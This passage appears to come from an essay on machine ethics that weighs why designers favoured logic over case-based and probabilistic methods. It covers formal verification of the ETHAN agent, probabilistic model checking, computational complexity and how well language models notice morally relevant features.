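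| Continue straight on | Collision with a manned aircraft (4) |

ETHAN turns left. Dennis and colleagues then used a model checker to verify that the agent does something unethical only when no more ethical plan is available. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) qualify this in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, saying that the agent chooses the most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs".

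If the planner overlooks the member of staff, turning right appears to endanger only the aircraft, so ETHAN turns right, towards the person. The proof still holds because it covers the comparison of labelled plans but not the labels. In these experiments, the team used a stand-in for the planner and programmed its routes and labels for each scenario. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, observe that this is common, with the case studies for several well-known systems either interpreting evidence very simply or receiving the facts ready-made.

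ETHAN's ranking also leaves out how likely a violation is. If turning left would certainly destroy the aircraft and the lights, while turning right would scratch the aircraft and carry a one-in-a-million risk of hitting somebody, ETHAN would still turn left.

Designers can also verify a system that judges actions by their results. In *Towards verifiably ethical robot behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield did so with a robot that predicts the consequences of its actions and tries to keep people from falling into a hole. They proved, for instance, that the robot selects an action it predicts will end with the person falling in only if it predicts the same result for every other action. The original robot had added up numerical scores for danger. Because the team wanted a proof, they replaced these scores with logical comparisons of how severe each outcome was and whether a human or a robot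 would suffer it.

The 2020 survey lists proofs for ten systems, eight of which use logic. Proof and logic clearly go together, but those eight are only about a quarter of the 33 logic-based systems. The true share may be higher, because Tolmeijer and colleagues note that some logic programmers use a model checker without mentioning it. Even so, while Dennis and her colleagues say that they wanted proofs, this motive remains a conjecture for most other researchers who used logic.

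A proof also needs a specification that people accept. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) ask what designers should prove when people disagree about a dilemma, and argue that collecting values from the people affected doesn't guarantee a correct system. They also think that verifying systems that learn entirely from examples may be beyond current methods. This is a reason to prefer logic to neural networks, but not to stored precedents or probability tables, which a program can inspect.

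### Guarantees that include probabilities

Suppose the care robot listens for signs of a fallen patient every ten minutes and recognizes them 90% of the time. An ordinary model checker would reject the requirement "the robot always notices a fall within three checks", because in one possible run all three checks miss it.

A probabilistic model checker calculates how likely the requirement is to hold. If the three checks are independent, the answer is 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999. If the system is a Markov decision process, the checker can also find the lowest and highest probabilities that any policy could achieve, and a policy that achieves each. PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, can now calculate bounds for some models in which the agent doesn't observe the full state.

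The designer can then promise a regulator that the robot will notice 99.9% of falls within half an hour. This promise depends on the numbers in the model. If the software misses a fall because the patient is lying silently on a thick carpet, it will probably miss it again ten minutes later, so the true figure is lower. A logical proof has a similar weakness, because it depends on the labels that ETHAN's planner supplies.

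By 2011, researchers had used PRISM to measure how reliably a model of an unmanned aircraft's control system followed some of the Rules of the Air. Most of the logic-based systems in the 2020 survey came later. The possibility of proof can therefore better explain why designers chose logic over learning than why they neglected probability.

### Missing cases and missing numbers

Case-based programs need collections of cases, and Zhong and colleagues remark that these are not readily available, although McLaren and Ashley could rely on published examples from engineering. The other case-based systems had no ready-made collection. Truth-Teller's dilemmas contained no decisions, MoralDM had to generate its own, and expert opinions had to be collected specially for the elder-care robot.

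Courts publish their decisions, and researchers in AI and law have used case-based reasoning much more than those in machine ethics. This supports the explanation but isn't conclusive, because judges in common-law countries also have to follow precedent, which gives researchers a second reason to model it.

Large collections of moral judgments now exist. Zhong and colleagues describe two: the Moral Machine website, with over 40 million decisions, and SCRUPLES, with 32,000 real-life situations. Researchers have mostly used such data to train models rather than as precedents. One reason may be that the data often record only what people chose, whereas the engineers' board also published its reasons, which gave SIROCCO its useful links between principles and facts. A shortage of good precedents therefore seems a plausible reason why there have been so few case-based systems, at least until moderation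 archives and language models became available.

Calculations require probabilities and utilities, which designers have often invented. Zhong and colleagues describe a household robot that scores each action from −5 to 5 on each of the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. Another robot rates danger from 0 to 10. A method for judging whole plans takes utilities as given and doesn't specify where they should come from.

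But having to invent utilities can't have been much of an obstacle, since 16 systems in the 2020 survey use optimization and only five use probabilistic reasoning. The shortage of probabilities may matter more. A designer can decide that a needless intrusion scores −5, but somebody has to measure how often the robot's software mistakes a falling book for a falling patient. The first ethical governor for autonomous weapons avoided this problem. According to Dennis and Fisher, its designers assumed that a weapon could identify targets accurately in battle and give a measure of its uncertainty, and they supplied this information in advance in their case studies.

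Logic requires less information from the people who provide the values. A pilot can easily say that hitting a person is worse than hitting runway lights, but would struggle to say how many times worse. Dennis and colleagues based ETHAN's scenarios on conversations with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot, and needed only an order of priority. This is an advantage when no reliable numbers exist, but a disadvantage when they do, because an order of priority can't include them.

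### The cost of calculating consequences

Rules may also have seemed to need less computation. Stenseke uses complexity theory to examine whether they do. Complexity theory is the study of how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of its size n, such as n² or n³. If the number of steps doubles with every added item, even a fast computer can solve only small problems in a reasonable time.

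If a machine already knows the value of each possible action, finding the best one is easy, because it needs to look at each action only once. The difficulty begins when it can combine actions, since two harmless actions may be harmful together. The order can matter too. Calling an ambulance before moving an injured patient is different from moving her first. If each action can occur at most once, Stenseke's formulas give these numbers of possible plans:

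| Available actions | Plans if order doesn't matter | Plans if order matters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 billion billion |

So far the machine has known what each plan would lead to. Uncertainty makes the problem harder:

- Calculating exact probabilities in an arbitrary Bayesian network is NP-hard, which means that no known method can solve every such problem in a tractable number of steps. Approximating the probabilities is NP-hard as well.
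- Planning for a fixed number of steps in a partially observable Markov decision process is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe to be harder still.
- If there is no limit on the number of steps, finding the best policy is undecidable, meaning that no program can solve every problem of this kind.

Stenseke also cites a direct comparison of moral principles by Felix Lindner and colleagues, who studied how hard it is to check whether a given plan is permissible. The work grows only in proportion to the size of the problem for two deontological principles, but the check is PSPACE-complete for utilitarianism. Checking principles about avoiding harm is between these two in difficulty, but still intractable in the worst case.

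The quick check that seems to favour rules applies only to a plan that somebody has already described in the right terms. Logical reasoning in general also takes a lot of computation. Determining whether a formula in propositional logic, the simplest kind, can be true is a standard example of an intractable problem. In first-order logic, which can also describe relations between things, no program can decide whether an arbitrary formula is valid. Stenseke concludes that most of the problems he considers are intractable, including those from consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics.

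Worst-case results are also of little use for judging how hard small or well-organized problems are. If a network is a chain in which each event depends only on the one before, a program can calculate its probabilities quickly. Doctors and weather forecasters use Bayesian networks despite the worst-case results. In machine ethics, Jeremy's arithmetic is trivial, and Kolker and colleagues' planner solved the small insulin problem almost instantly. Cloos's much more ambitious Utilibot, however, remained a design.

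The amount of computation required can therefore explain why nobody has built a robot that foresees every consequence, but not why so few researchers wrote modest programs that use probabilities. Designers' beliefs about how much computation each approach needs may have mattered more. Stenseke attributes part of deontology's appeal to the common view that it is computationally simpler than its alternatives. His explanation is plausible, but he cites people who hold the view, not designers who chose rules because of it.

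### Did machine learning replace case-based reasoning?

Zhong and colleagues call case-based reasoning "noticeably outdated" in machine ethics and believe the rise of machine learning is the reason. Both techniques use examples to make decisions, but the researchers think machine learning appears more scalable and efficient.

If this is right, case-based systems should have given way to learning systems over time. Dividing the 50 entries in the 2020 survey by date gives a rough test. Some systems appear in more than one column because they combine techniques, and systems that use only optimization appear in none of them:

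| Period | Entries | Logic | Learning | Case-based | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–2011 | 19 | 10 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 2012–2018 | 31 | 23 | 6 | 0 | 3 |

Case-based reasoning did disappear from the sample, but the share of systems that used learning barely changed before 2019, from 16% to 19%. Over the same period, the share that used logic rose from 53% to 74%. The numbers are small, and the survey's selection of papers may have affected them, so they can't rule out the explanation. But machine learning can't be why logic led in the first place, because logic already had more than twice as many systems as case-based reasoning before 2012.

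The explanation fits later years and neighbouring fields better. In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) complain that logic-based work has received less attention than machine learning in research on AI alignment. Logic-based papers may well be rare in that field.

Learning also doesn't do everything that case-based reasoning does. A trained neural network may give the same verdict as the closest precedent, but it doesn't show the user that precedent, so the user can't read and dispute it. Zhong and colleagues themselves warn that learned systems are opaque. Machine learning has also recently helped revive case-based reasoning. Case law grounding uses learned embeddings to retrieve precedents, so "outdated" fits the programs of 1994 and 2003 better than the idea behind them.

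### Habit and a shared language

Researchers may use the technique they already know. Tolmeijer and colleagues hint at this when they recommend that anyone who links a technology to a type of ethics should have a better technical reason than familiarity. They also describe machine ethics as a set of clusters whose members confirm one another's assumptions and rarely talk to the other clusters. One cluster works on norms for groups of agents, another translates ethical theories into logic, and a third uses machine learning.

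The histories of individual systems fit this suggestion. Ashley had modelled legal argument from cases before he and McLaren built Truth-Teller. The team behind ETHAN extended an existing agent language from the same software framework as their model checker. But this evidence is weak, because people who know a tool well usually also know what it is good for. A proper test would use researchers who moved into machine ethics from other fields, and measure whether their earlier technique predicts their later choice better than the problem they were trying to solve does. Neither survey includes such a test.

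Familiarity alone also can't explain why so many people who entered the field knew logic. One reason may be that, as Kim, Hooker and Donaldson remark, formal logic is one of the few languages that computer scientists and moral philosophers share. Deontic logic, for example, came from philosophy. A philosopher can read a formal version of the doctrine of double effect and object to a particular line, which is harder to do with a similarity score.

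This explains the lack of case-based systems better than the lack of probabilistic ones. Philosophers who write about risk or moral uncertainty, such as MacAskill and colleagues, also use probabilities and expected values, so computer scientists would have found a second shared language in that part of philosophy.

### What logic costs

Counting papers may also make logic look more successful than it has been in working machines. Zhong and colleagues praise its clarity, but find few complete implementations and several papers that only describe an idea or implement part of it. One team developed a logic for a war-fighting robot that obeys divine commands. Their program could check proofs but not discover them, as a robot would have to do to answer questions such as whether it may destroy a particular building.

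People also have to encode all the relevant information by hand. SIROCCO needed the same kind of work, and Tolmeijer and colleagues found that only 27% of the systems, across all techniques, process their input automatically, so the problem isn't specific to logic. But it undermines the claim that rules are the easy option, because after the designer of a rule-based robot writes the rules, somebody still has to translate every new situation into the terms those rules contain.

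Rules are brittle when something happens that their author did not foresee. The care robot's rule about a fallen patient doesn't cover one who is stuck in the bath. Non-monotonic logic doesn't help with an exception that nobody has described. ETHAN has a procedure for unforeseen circumstances, but it depends on a planner that can work out which ethical concerns a completely new plan might violate.

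Case-based systems cope somewhat better with unfamiliar situations, as when MoralDM's cases filled gaps in its rules. But retrieval can also fail in such situations, and a probabilistic model can't allow for a possibility its designer left out. Brittleness is therefore less a reason to prefer these methods to logic than a reason to doubt that being explicit makes rules safe.

### What language models have made cheaper

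Language models have greatly reduced the work of encoding cases, as in ProEthica, or made encoding unnecessary, as in case law grounding. This removes much of the practical objection to case-based reasoning and makes an archive of old decisions far more useful to a designer than it was in 2003.

However, the same models can also help to write rules, and Ciabattoni, Horty and Mateis intend to use them this way in their project. Easier encoding makes both techniques more practical but doesn't show which is better. It also moves some of the risk to the translation step, because if a language model leaves something out when it translates a situation into logic, a proof about the later steps won't reveal the omission.

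Language models have helped less with probabilities. They can provide an estimate of how often older people fall at night, but someone still has to test the microphone in a particular bedroom to find out how often it gives a false alarm.

There is also no good evidence that language models have solved the problem of noticing what matters morally. *Beyond Verdicts*, a review by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar for a major AI conference in 2026, examined 69 papers that tested the moral competence of language models. Almost all gave the model a short scenario in which somebody had already picked out the morally relevant features. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%.

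By their assessment, only one paper, which used text-based adventure games, gave models a raw stream of information in which they had to find the relevant details. Of the 69 papers, 66 used test cases that were fixed in advance, and only three tested whether a model could tell when it needed more information. A third of the papers examined how models weigh morally relevant features, but some measured this only indirectly, by changing a scenario and checking whether the answer changed.

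The review's search ended in July 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then. Because it reviewed tests, it shows that researchers had hardly measured this ability, not that models lack it. Still, the reviewers thought that the models of the time appeared unable to pick out morally relevant features from sound, images and video as they could from text.

Suppose the care robot is tidying the kitchen while the patient talks on the phone. The radio is on, and three unopened letters are on the table. The caller says he is from her bank, and she asks the robot to bring her purse. A tester who described this as "a stranger may be trying to defraud an elderly woman" would already have done the hardest part. The robot could apply a rule against assisting fraud, consult a file of similar incidents or estimate how many such calls are genuine, but only after noticing that the phone call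 mattered more than the letters or the radio.
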